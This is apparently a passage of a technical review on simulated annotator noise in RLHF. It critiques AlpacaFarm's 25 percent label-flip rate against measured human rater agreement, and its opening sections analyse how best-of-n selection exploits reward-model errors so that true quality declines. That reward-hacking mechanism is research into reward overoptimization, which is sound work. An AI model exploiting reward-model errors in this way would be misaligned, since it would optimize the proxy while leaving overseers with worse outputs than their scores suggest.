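Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds independent Gaussian error. The highest of n normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says this maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln n). If the error variance is 0.25, picking the highest score yields an average true quality of 1.58 at n = 16 and 2.90 at n = 1,000. A fourfold loss of information would raise the error variance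 to 1 and lower these averages to 1.25 and 2.29.

A decline is possible if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when independent errors have light tails and true quality has no upper limit, selecting ever higher scores raises true quality without limit. It also proves that when the errors have sufficiently heavy tails, true quality returns to the starting average, because an enormous score then almost always comes from one enormous error unrelated to quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful.

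Uniform flips seem an unlikely source of heavy-tailed errors. Each flip changes one label, and a score pools evidence from many labels, which tends to make its errors roughly normal. Measurements also suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal, though the results for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they could observe only the scores, not the errors.

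The errors can also depend on the response. Kwa and colleagues think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear light-tailed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Kwa and colleagues give a neat example in which the error is zero on average at every level of quality and still does damage. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one point of average get a Gaussian error with variance 4, and all others get no error. Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average true quality of 0.74, but raising the cutoff to 3 lowers it to 0.34. Most scores above 3 belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit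 for extreme cutoffs at 0. It should be 1, because the best of the noisy responses have a slight edge that eventually dominates, but the decline at ordinary cutoffs is real.)

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that best-of-n can do worse than a random pick. If the errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on quality, extreme selection converges on the level of quality where the spread is largest, and best-of-n does worse than random when that level is below average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that the same can happen on questions with a right answer, when scores vary a lot among the wrong answers.

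Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a decline in best-of-n performance. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the score ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly and best-of-n still declined. Best-of-64 returns a response from the top 1 percent of scores nearly half the time, but errors in that 1 percent hardly affect accuracy averaged over all pairs. Such declines were rare in the public data Gui and colleagues examined, and all of them were in code generation. But those data had only 32 responses per prompt, too few to show what happens at n = 1,000.

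### How flips could still cause a fall

Every label is equally likely to be flipped, but the resulting errors in the reward model's scores may not be uniform. The flips mostly cancel out for common kinds of response, which have many labels, but leave a larger error for unusual responses, which have few.

A made-up example shows how this could produce a decline. Suppose 90 percent of a policy's responses are familiar enough for the reward model to score them almost perfectly, and their quality follows a standard normal distribution. The other 10 percent are odd, perhaps rambling, and each is one point worse than the familiar average. Few responses like these appeared in the reward model's training data, so its scores for them have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n works well here, with an average true quality of about 2.0 at n = 32 and 3.2 at n = 1,024.

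Flipping a quarter of the labels cuts the information in them by a factor of four, which doubles the standard deviation of the reward model's errors relative to real differences in quality. This barely matters for familiar responses, but for odd ones the standard deviation grows from 1 to 2. Average true quality now reaches about 1.45 at n = 32, falls to 0.85 at n = 256, and is about −0.1 at n = 1,024, no better than a response picked at random. The flips don't favor any kind of response, but best-of-n favors odd ones because it picks those the reward model overrates and ignores those it underrates.

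The example assumes that the reward model scores the odd responses inaccurately and that they are worse than the rest. If they were as good as the rest on average, heavy selection would waste effort but wouldn't make responses worse than they were at the start. Real errors are also correlated, so a reward model might overrate a whole style of response, or underrate it so much that it is never selected.

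Flips might instead hasten a decline that would have happened anyway. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n is R = d(a − b·d), and they associate a with ordinary independent noise and b with unfamiliar responses. Suppose flips halve a and leave b unchanged, which is surely too simple. The peak would then come at half the distance d. Because d grows very slowly with n, a peak at n = 22,000 would move to about n = 25. AlpacaFarm's experiments stopped at n = 1,024, so a decline created by flips would look the same as one that flips only moved into that range.

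Both explanations attribute the decline to lost information. If they are right, a reward model trained on a small clean dataset should show much the same decline as one trained on 10,000 labels with injected flips. The matching clean dataset would have 2,500 labels if the pairs were nearly even and fewer if they were lopsided. If no clean dataset of any size reproduced the decline, the flips would have to be causing it in some other way, such as by distorting the scores as described above.

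### Whether the noise is "unbiased"

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that flips lower the simulator's agreement with people. They argue that the simulator is no less faithful as a result, because the noise is "unbiased" and the flipped and unflipped annotators represent the same underlying preference function.

Uniform flips are more accurately called symmetric than unbiased. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't change the favorite on each pair or add a new preference for, say, politeness or lists. But in the usual statistical sense, an unbiased measurement equals the true value on average, and flipped labels don't. A 95 percent preference averages 72.5 percent, and collecting more labels brings it no closer to 95. Chowdhury and colleagues accordingly describe the change in log-odds as a bias.

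The claim about a shared preference function is true if the function only lists which response wins each pair. If it means a set of Bradley–Terry scores, which the reward model learns, the flipped labels generally don't fit any such set. An ordinary fit to sparse comparisons can also put two responses in the wrong order. Even if the errors were unbiased, the reward model wouldn't be guaranteed to be safe, as the example from Kwa and colleagues shows.

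The claim also concerns only the noise, not the annotators it is added to. Dubois and colleagues measured the simulated annotators' bias by comparing the majority vote of four simulated labels with the majority vote of four crowdworkers. The two votes differed on 38 percent of pairs for the unflipped pool and 35 percent for the flipped one. Flips would normally increase the difference, so the three-point drop is probably chance. Some of the disagreement also comes from chance in the human votes, since two panels of four crowdworkers wouldn't always agree either. The rest reflects preferences that the pool and the crowdworkers don't share, and collecting more labels from the same pool would average out the flips but leave that disagreement in place.

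## Whether a 25 percent flip rate matches human disagreement

Dubois and colleagues chose a 25 percent flip rate because it made the win rate fall. Other researchers have since defended the same figure by arguing that people disagree about that often. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) took their labels from a gold reward model and mislabeled 25 percent of the pairs to simulate human disagreement rates, which they noted are "often around 25%" or more. But raters who each mislabel 25 percent of pairs at random disagree with one another much more than 25 percent of the time.

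### From disagreement to a flip rate

An error is a mismatch between a label and the right answer, while a disagreement is a mismatch between two labels. Suppose two raters make independent errors at rates ε₁ and ε₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂

If both err at the same rate ε, this becomes 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). A 25 percent flip rate therefore produces 37.5 percent disagreement, one and a half times what Coste and colleagues set out to simulate. Solving for ε gives the flip rate that matches a measured agreement rate A:

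ε = ½[1 − √(2A − 1)]

| Agreement between two raters | Disagreement | Matching flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 11% |
| 75% | 25% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 18% |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 28% |

To disagree 25 percent of the time, two simulated raters each need a flip rate of about 15 percent. The disagreement rate equals one rater's flip rate, ε₁, only if the other's, ε₂, is zero. Comparing a rater's labels with a trustworthy answer key would therefore measure that rater's flip rate directly.

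The closest thing to such a comparison is in *RLTHF* (2025), where a model judged 25 percent of the human labels in HH-RLHF (a dialogue dataset) and 20 percent of those in TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) to be wrong. Reversing those labels before training raised the policy's win rate over the starting model from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on TL;DR. Many of the corrections were therefore probably right, but the model must make mistakes too. If it were wrong on 10 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, independently of the human raters, the human error rate would be 19 percent instead of 25.

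Some disagreements may not involve an error. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters considered it reasonable in 75 percent of cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34 percent. So in at least 41 percent of these cases, a rater considered GPT-4's judgment reasonable but was unwilling to switch to it.

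### What the 60 to 75 percent range measures

Coste and colleagues also report that agreement among human annotators is typically between 60 and 75 percent. This corresponds to flip rates of about 28 to 15 percent, so a 25 percent flip rate is within that range, toward the noisy end.

*DMoERM* (2024) repeats the range with the same three citations, and *TaP* (2025) uses it as a benchmark for its own annotators. But the three cited studies measured quite different things.

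In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to choose the best of four texts. Two labelers chose the same text 38 percent of the time for story continuations and 46 percent for summaries, compared with 25 percent if they had chosen at random. These rates need converting before they can be used in a formula for two options. If labelers either recognize the best text or pick at random, and they recognized it equally often in pairs, they would agree 59 percent of the time for story continuations and 64 percent for summaries.

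*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that pairs of labelers agreed 72 percent of the time in the training data. The 66 percent that Dubois and colleagues reported is how often one crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others. A majority is usually more reliable than one person, so two individual crowdworkers should agree less often, perhaps 61 or 62 percent of the time.

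Putting these figures on a common scale, along with two newer ones, gives:

| Study | Comparison | Agreement | Matching flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers, best of four continuations | 38% | 29% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers, best of four summaries | 46% | 24% |
| Dubois and colleagues | One crowdworker and a majority of three | 66% | 26% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, pairs of summaries | 72% | 17% |
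| *TaP* | Two annotators, pairs of responses | nearly 80% | 11% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two raters, ties left out | 81% | 11% |

All of these flip rates are based on the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. The rates range from 11 to 29 percent, depending on the task, the raters and the form of the question, so no single flip rate could represent human raters in general. A researcher would do better to measure agreement on their own task than to use a rate from another study.

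Ties can inflate the apparent noise. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, agreement fell from 81 to 63 percent. With three possible answers, a rater who calls a pair a tie disagrees with one who slightly prefers response A, although neither has reversed anything. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, subtract both figures from 100 and report that 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' preferences are "noisy", by which they mean contrary to the ground truth. The lower figure really corresponds to an error rate of about 11 percent per rater, and the higher one has no simple conversion. (The raters weren't crowdworkers either.)

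Studies with larger panels sometimes report the share of pairs on which at least one annotator disagrees. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found such splits on 24 percent of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. A 25 percent flip rate would split a panel of three on 56 percent of pairs. The exclusions lower the 24 percent figure somewhat, but it doesn't support a flip rate that high.

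### Other reasons for a flip rate

One can defend 25 percent more directly by asking what kind of rater would produce it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges each pair carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise picks at random. AlpacaFarm's flip rate corresponds to a probability of one half, meaning a rater who guesses on about half the pairs.

That seems a lot for paid workers who passed a test, but someone who guessed on half of the questions and otherwise matched the authors' answers would have about a 73 percent chance of passing, which took at least 18 right answers out of 25. So AlpacaFarm's screening very likely excluded pure guessers but could easily have admitted people whose attention wanders.

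Later papers give other rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent, which corresponds to about 90 to 68 percent agreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* cites Coste and colleagues as a precedent but flips 15 percent of labels, which happens to be almost exactly the rate that would produce 25 percent disagreement.

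*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls flipping a fixed share of pairs a "standard protocol" and uses it to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Flips are a reasonable model of some noise, but subjective labels aren't random.

In the synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), far fewer labels flip than the paper's description of the noise might suggest. The experiment adds Gaussian noise to the difference between two rewards. The paper describes roughly 30 percent of pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the noisy label can differ from the clean one, and calls this a realistic level of annotator disagreement. However, the reward differences have a standard deviation of about 6.3, while the noise has one of 0.5. With those settings, the noise reverses only about 2.5 percent of labels, and two simulated annotators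 would disagree on about 3.5 percent of pairs.

Sun et al. cite Dubois et al. and Coste et al. on label noise, but their simulations make errors more likely on close pairs, which they consider more realistic. The average error rate then depends on which pairs the dataset contains, so there is no single percentage that applies to every dataset and needs justifying.

### AlpacaFarm's "variance" figures

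Dubois and colleagues compared their simulator's inconsistency with that of people. They measured how often a held-out label differs from the majority of three others, which they call variance. Variance was 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool, 0.43 for the pool with 25 percent flips, and 0.35 for crowdworkers. They describe AlpacaFarm as close to the human figure. But the flips moved the pool from 0.09 below that figure to 0.08 above it, so the flipped pool matches people barely better than the unflipped one.

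The team's AlpacaEval documentation warns that this isn't variance in the usual statistical sense. It isn't a flip rate either, because the majority of three can also be wrong. To convert it, suppose that every label departs from the annotator's usual choice with probability e, independently and equally often on every pair. A majority of three then departs with probability m = 3e² − 2e³, and a held-out label differs from that majority with probability

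e + m − 2em

Here "error" means a departure from what the same annotator, pool or crowd would usually choose, whether or not that choice is right. The last two columns of this table are calculations from the published figures, not measurements:

| Source of labels | Published "variance" | Implied error per label | Implied agreement between two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | 85% |
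| Pool | 0.26 | 20% | 68% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% | 61% |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% | 55% |

The published figures allow one check on the method. Flipping 25 percent of a set of labels in which 20 percent are already wrong gives an error rate of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 35 percent. The formula then predicts a variance of 0.43, the value Dubois and colleagues reported. Two labels from the flipped pool would agree only about 55 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

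A flip rate of about 12 percent, rather than 25, would raise the pool's error rate from 20 percent to the crowdworkers' 27 percent. In the sweep by Dubois and colleagues, even a 17.5 percent flip rate produced no overoptimization. A pool tuned to match human variance would therefore probably not have reproduced the decline they wanted to capture.

This result is fairly robust to small errors in the inputs. The human figure rests on about 650 pairs with four labels each, so it could easily be wrong by a point or two. Lowering it by two points changes the required flip rate to 9 percent, and raising it by two points changes the rate to 14 percent. The assumption of equal error on every pair matters more. If annotators in the pool instead chose at random on about half of the pairs and always chose the same response on the rest, the required rate would be about 15 percent. That version predicts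 a variance of 0.42 for the flipped pool, which is too close to the reported 0.43 to rule it out.

The flip rate needed to match human disagreement also depends on how consistent the simulated annotator was before noise was added. For the single GPT-4 prompt, the calculated rate is about 22 percent, so 25 percent would have been a decent approximation. But Dubois and colleagues applied it to a pool of annotators that already supplied most of the inconsistency.

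Even the 22 percent is uncertain. At temperature zero, the verdict from the GPT-4 prompt can still change with the order of the two responses or the order of the pairs in a batch. AlpacaEval lists a variance of 0.19, not 0.10, for what seems to be the same annotator, and that higher variance would lower the required flip rate to about 17 percent.

AlpacaEval's table also includes an annotator that nearly matches human variance without any injected flips. A single ChatGPT prompt has a variance of 34.1 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for people. But it agrees with the crowdworkers' majority choice only 57.3 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates in the table, while an individual crowdworker agrees 65.7 percent of the time. A simulated annotator chosen for its variance alone can therefore be about as inconsistent as a person but often prefer different responses.

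### Different crowds with the same agreement rate

The hypothetical careless crowd from earlier, which makes random errors in a quarter of all labels, has an agreement rate of 62.5 percent. So does the hypothetical toss-up crowd, which labels three quarters of the pairs by coin toss. A divided crowd, in which a quarter of the raters always prefer the opposite of what the others prefer, also has this rate.

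| Crowd | Two raters agree | A rater repeats an earlier choice | Four raters split 2–2 | "Variance" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | 62.5% | 62.5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Toss-up | 62.5% | 62.5% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Divided | 62.5% | 100% | 21% | 0.33 |

Asking people the same question twice would identify the divided crowd, because its members would give the same answer both times. Labels from different people can't distinguish it from the careless crowd if new raters judge each pair. If the same raters judge several pairs, recording who gave each label would help, because any two raters in the divided crowd would agree on either every pair or none.

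The share of pairs on which four annotators split 2–2 helps show whether their disagreement is concentrated on close pairs. If three quarters of the pairs are close, and annotators guess on those and agree on the rest, 28 percent of all pairs should split evenly (0.75 × 6/16). If annotators instead flip each label with probability 0.25 on every pair, the share should be 21 percent (6 × 0.75² × 0.25²). This seven-point difference would show up clearly in a sample of 650 pairs, the number that AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers labeled four times.

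Published figures can sometimes narrow down why raters disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If labelers and researchers all made independent errors at the same rate on every comparison, the majority vote would have raised agreement to about 78 percent. If they instead chose at random on some comparisons and always agreed on the rest, agreement would have stayed at 72 percent, because the majority of random choices is still random. The second explanation therefore looks wrong for those summaries.

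That doesn't make uniform flips right, because a divided crowd or a milder mixture of easy and hard pairs would also reach 78 percent. No single flip rate fits the researchers' agreement with one another, which ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons (a flip rate of 23 percent) to 80 percent on the easiest (a flip rate of 11 percent).

If all raters make the same errors, they still agree 100 percent of the time, so the conversion gives a flip rate of zero. Variance doesn't measure shared errors either. AlpacaEval's rule that always picks the longer response has zero variance, however poor its choices are.

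High agreement among language models needs the same caution. In *TaP*, the models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for people. If their errors were independent, 90 percent agreement would mean that each model is wrong about 5 percent of the time. But if the models share a bias toward certain kinds of answer, their true error rate could be much higher.

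## What measurements of human raters show about disagreement

Researchers fairly often collect several labels per pair, but they rarely ask the same person the same question twice. Repeat questions would help distinguish careless raters from raters with different tastes. Because they are rare, it is much easier to find out which pairs people disagree on than why they disagree.

### Pairs that divide people

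*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is the best-known case against treating disagreement as noise. They obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and said whether the better response was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores served as the preference. Diverging pairs, on which annotators disagreed about which response was better, made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2.

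One careless click can make the raters of a pair disagree. With four raters per pair and no ties, a uniform flip rate of just under 12 percent would produce disagreement on 39 percent of pairs. Strong disagreements are more informative. One annotator significantly preferred response A and another significantly preferred response B on 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2. Carelessness could still explain these pairs, but near-ties don't easily explain them, because someone who can barely separate two responses shouldn't call one of them significantly better.

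The team studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three authors then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
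| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses, one complies | 5% | 4% |
| Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75 percent of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

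The coding doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The coders inferred the causes from the responses, without the annotators' own reasons. They knew that people had disagreed about each pair and were looking for an explanation, and two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or layout. They also coded only diverging pairs, so differences in verbosity may be just as common on pairs where everyone agreed. On samples this small, the percentages could easily be off by 10 points, and the coders agreed only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

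The categories are still plausible. One MultiPref prompt asks whether gold or silver is better for a gift necklace. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and some people could easily prefer the short one. Zhang and colleagues point out that individuals often disagree about length even though raters as a whole favor longer answers. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers favored longer responses overall, but they might either have all leaned slightly toward length or have been split between a majority who liked long answers and a minority who disliked them.

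Differences in agreement between topics are firmer evidence of item-dependent noise, because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of why raters disagreed. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time overall, which corresponds to a flip rate of 17 percent. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, which corresponds to about 75 percent agreement and a flip rate of 14.5 percent. For the arts it was 0.35, which corresponds to about 67 percent agreement and a flip rate of 20.5 percent. Using the overall flip rate for both topics would overstate the noise in law and regulation and understate it in the arts, by about 3 percentage points each.

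Agreement also depends on the question and on how far apart the options are. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed only 56 percent of the time, but they were more consistent on pairs that a language model had scored far apart.

In many disagreements, one rater calls a tie and the other picks a side. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), this happened 46 percent of the time when two people compared research proposals. They gave the same answer 44 percent of the time and chose opposite sides only 10 percent of the time. If the form had forced a choice and people had chosen at random when they saw a tie, those cases alone would have raised the rate of opposite choices from 10 to 33 percent. This is noise, but it falls on close pairs, whereas flipping labels uniformly spreads it over all pairs.

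### One set of pairs, labeled in two ways

If taste explains most disagreement, the same two people should keep disagreeing about the same pairs. Data from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) can partly test this. In the study, 33 graduate students labeled 720 pairs from HH-RLHF in two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose one or said they had no preference. Two students labeled each pair, and the same students worked in both formats at different times. The instructions left "quality" deliberately vague to allow for personal interpretation.

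The ratings imply a choice, since one response usually gets the higher score. It is therefore possible to compare students with one another and with themselves:

| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two students, direct choices | 59% | 19% |
| Two students, choices implied by ratings | 54% | 14% |
| One student, direct choice and choice implied by ratings | 60% | 12% |

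In the remaining cases, one answer was a tie and the other wasn't. Students contradicted themselves 12 percent of the time and one another 14 to 19 percent of the time. Uniform label flips would make these rates equal, while stable differences in taste would make self-contradiction rare. The observed rates fall between these two patterns, somewhat closer to the one uniform flips would produce. Some of the self-contradiction probably comes from the change of format, so 12 percent is best treated as an upper estimate of how often these students would have contradicted themselves if they had answered the same question twice in the same format.

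Strong disagreements seldom recurred from one format to the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart, then measured how much the two formats' sets of ambiguous cases overlapped. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by 0.11 to 0.15, so the pairs themselves had a small effect on where students strongly disagreed.

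The paper attributes the low overlap to the task format: people find different pairs difficult when they rate than when they choose. That may be right, but ordinary inconsistency would produce the same result, and the two explanations can't be separated without repeating the task in the same format. Two labels per pair also often fail to reveal ambiguity. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are true toss-ups and everyone agrees on the rest. Two raters will disagree on about half of the toss-ups in each round, so the overlap will be only 0.5 even though ambiguity in the pairs causes all the disagreement. The result is harder to reconcile with stable differences in taste, which should have made the same two students disagree on the same pairs both times.

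### Asking the same person again

The most direct test of within-rater variability is to have raters judge the same pairs again, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own past conversations. Only one response in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time.

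If each answer had departed from the person's usual choice independently and equally often on every pair, this would mean a flip rate of 20 percent. With only 75 comparisons, any rate from about 13 to 32 percent fits. AlpacaFarm's 25 percent is therefore quite believable as a measure of one person's inconsistency. These comparisons are the best support for that figure in any of the human data, and they fit the purpose Dubois and colleagues intended for the flips.

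However, the figure may exaggerate how often people reversed themselves. The form had an "about the same" option, and switching from a preference to that option seems to count as a failure to repeat. In the main data, 18 percent of answers were ties. If the same share of the repeat answers were ties, only 14 percent would be true reversals, and the flip rate among definite choices would be about 9 percent.

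People repeated 74 percent of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59 percent of those they had called "slightly better". Uniform flips would give the same rate for both. The gap is in the direction we would expect if noise depends on the item, but it could be chance, since there were only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences. Because of the gap, the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

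Participants judged responses to their own questions, so no two people saw the same pair, and the study can't show whether they agreed with themselves more often than with others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) allows that comparison for a different task, in which people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. People rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Different people's ratings of overall similarity had a correlation of only 0.47. These raters seem to have been much more self-consistent than identical noisy annotators would be. However, judging similarity isn't the same as choosing a preferred response, and staying within one point on a five-point scale is not very demanding.

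### Failing to notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a more dramatic kind of instability. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of those choices, each person saw the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had chosen, and was asked why it was better. Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 percent went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

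The swap tests whether participants can recognize one of two unfamiliar texts as the one they picked, with no label and without the other text on the screen. It doesn't measure whether they chose at random, because they had already chosen before the swap. A rater who would choose the same response every time could miss the swap, and so could a rater who had tossed a coin. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses, and the platform records the original choice.

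The written reasons suggest that many choices had a basis. In 69 of the 200 swapped trials, the reason matched the response the person had originally chosen, although the page showed the other one. One participant praised an answer for detailing what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original choice did. Another 42 reasons matched the swapped-in response, and 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Language models sorted the reasons, with manual checks, so the counts are a little uncertain. The vague reasons could come from careless raters or from people who dislike explaining themselves.

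Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 percent of the time, a less prominent result but better evidence of noisy choices. If they and the original annotators made independent errors at the same rate, each group would have flipped about 33 percent of its labels. Close pairs or different tastes could also produce 56 percent agreement. Wu later trains reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but the 91 percent figure can't be used to decide how many labels to corrupt.

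### Raters who use the scale differently

Most of the evidence about stable differences among raters comes from scores rather than choices between two responses, but raters can give very different scores and still make the same choices. For example, if one rater scores every response 20 points higher than another rater does, both prefer the same response in each pair.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured such differences in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses rated on a 100-point scale by people from 75 countries. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a line that converts a shared reward model's score into that person's rating. The line's offset measures how generous the rater is, and its slope measures how strongly the rating responds to the score. Since a line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, the method shifts each line toward the average, with larger shifts for people with fewer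 ratings.

These personal lines reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6 percent, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3. The reduction was almost as large, 7.6 percent, when Raj fitted the lines to the earlier ratings and tested them on the later ones, so the differences persist over time. Offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent. Demographic information helped little. Of six characteristics, only gender was clearly related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2 percent of their variation.

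None of this changes which response the model expects a rater to prefer. Raj proves that a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so accuracy on pairs stays the same. When Raj tried the method on MultiPref, where people had compared responses, the gain was only 0.5 percent. The method assumes continuous ratings and fits comparisons poorly, so the small gain doesn't mean that MultiPref's raters were alike.

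The slopes rule out a split as extreme as the one in the hypothetical divided crowd, where a quarter of raters always disagree with the rest. Those raters would have negative slopes, but only one of the 1,394 adjusted slopes in PRISM was negative. The adjustment hides some unusual raters by pulling them toward the average, but it probably could not hide a quarter of all raters. People who disagree about particular responses apparently still share a broad idea of what a good response looks like.

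Ghafouri and colleagues also used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They argue that inconsistency is systematic and biased in one direction, which would be a serious problem for simulations that flip labels uniformly. Their evidence depends on two different measures of inconsistency.

Among 683 candidate cases in PRISM, 136 had one person giving near-identical items scores at least 15 points apart. All but one of the 136 involved identical prompts, but only 65 also involved identical responses, and in 44 of those the response came from the same model. Those 44 are true repeats, with an average gap of 35 points, while the items in the other 92 may have deserved different scores. The 44 repeats can't be turned into an error rate without a count of the identical repeats that people scored consistently.

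The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand and judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had made one up on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. Four looked like confusion or inattention. For example, one person gave scores of 47 and 1 on separate occasions to a response that merely repeated the prompt. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion. All 18 cases with greetings or similar small talk fell into the "no preference" group, which follows almost directly from how the researchers defined that group.

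The claim about direction comes from PluriHarms, which uses a different measure. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, PluriHarms divides the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance within random groups of the same rater's scores. Raters with a low ratio, whom PluriHarms calls consistent, gave higher harm scores on average (correlation −0.65).

But some prompts within a theme are more harmful than others. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe self-harm prompts can get a high ratio, while one who gives them all a 95 gets a low one. Part of the correlation could therefore come from the measure itself. The correlation is good evidence that strict and lenient raters use the scale differently, but weaker evidence that people become more lenient when they are being inconsistent.

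The 13-point shift in mean harm ratings is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much. The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6 percent of prompts, but this figure seems to add together two counts. The appendix describes panels of five raters, with a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing the inconsistent raters alone would then flip about 11 percent.

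Even 11 percent is more than symmetric noise should cause, although a few prompts near the threshold would cross it by chance. The inconsistency also varied smoothly across the group rather than being confined to a few bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. A simulator would probably do better with raters at a range of consistency levels than with a few who guess and others who are perfect.

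### Errors in the same direction

Two prompt pairs in PluriHarms show neatly how individual instability can either cancel out or turn into shared error. Each pair makes what Ghafouri and colleagues consider the same request in different words. One pair asks how to find weaknesses in a closed-source app, and the other how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. On both, a little under a quarter of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the two wordings. For the app, the changes went both ways, and the average moved by only one point (48 to 49). For the reactor, one wording averaged 80 and the other 65. Uniform flips have no way of producing that 15-point shift. (The wordings may not be perfectly equivalent, since only one of them mentions "ignoring alarms".)

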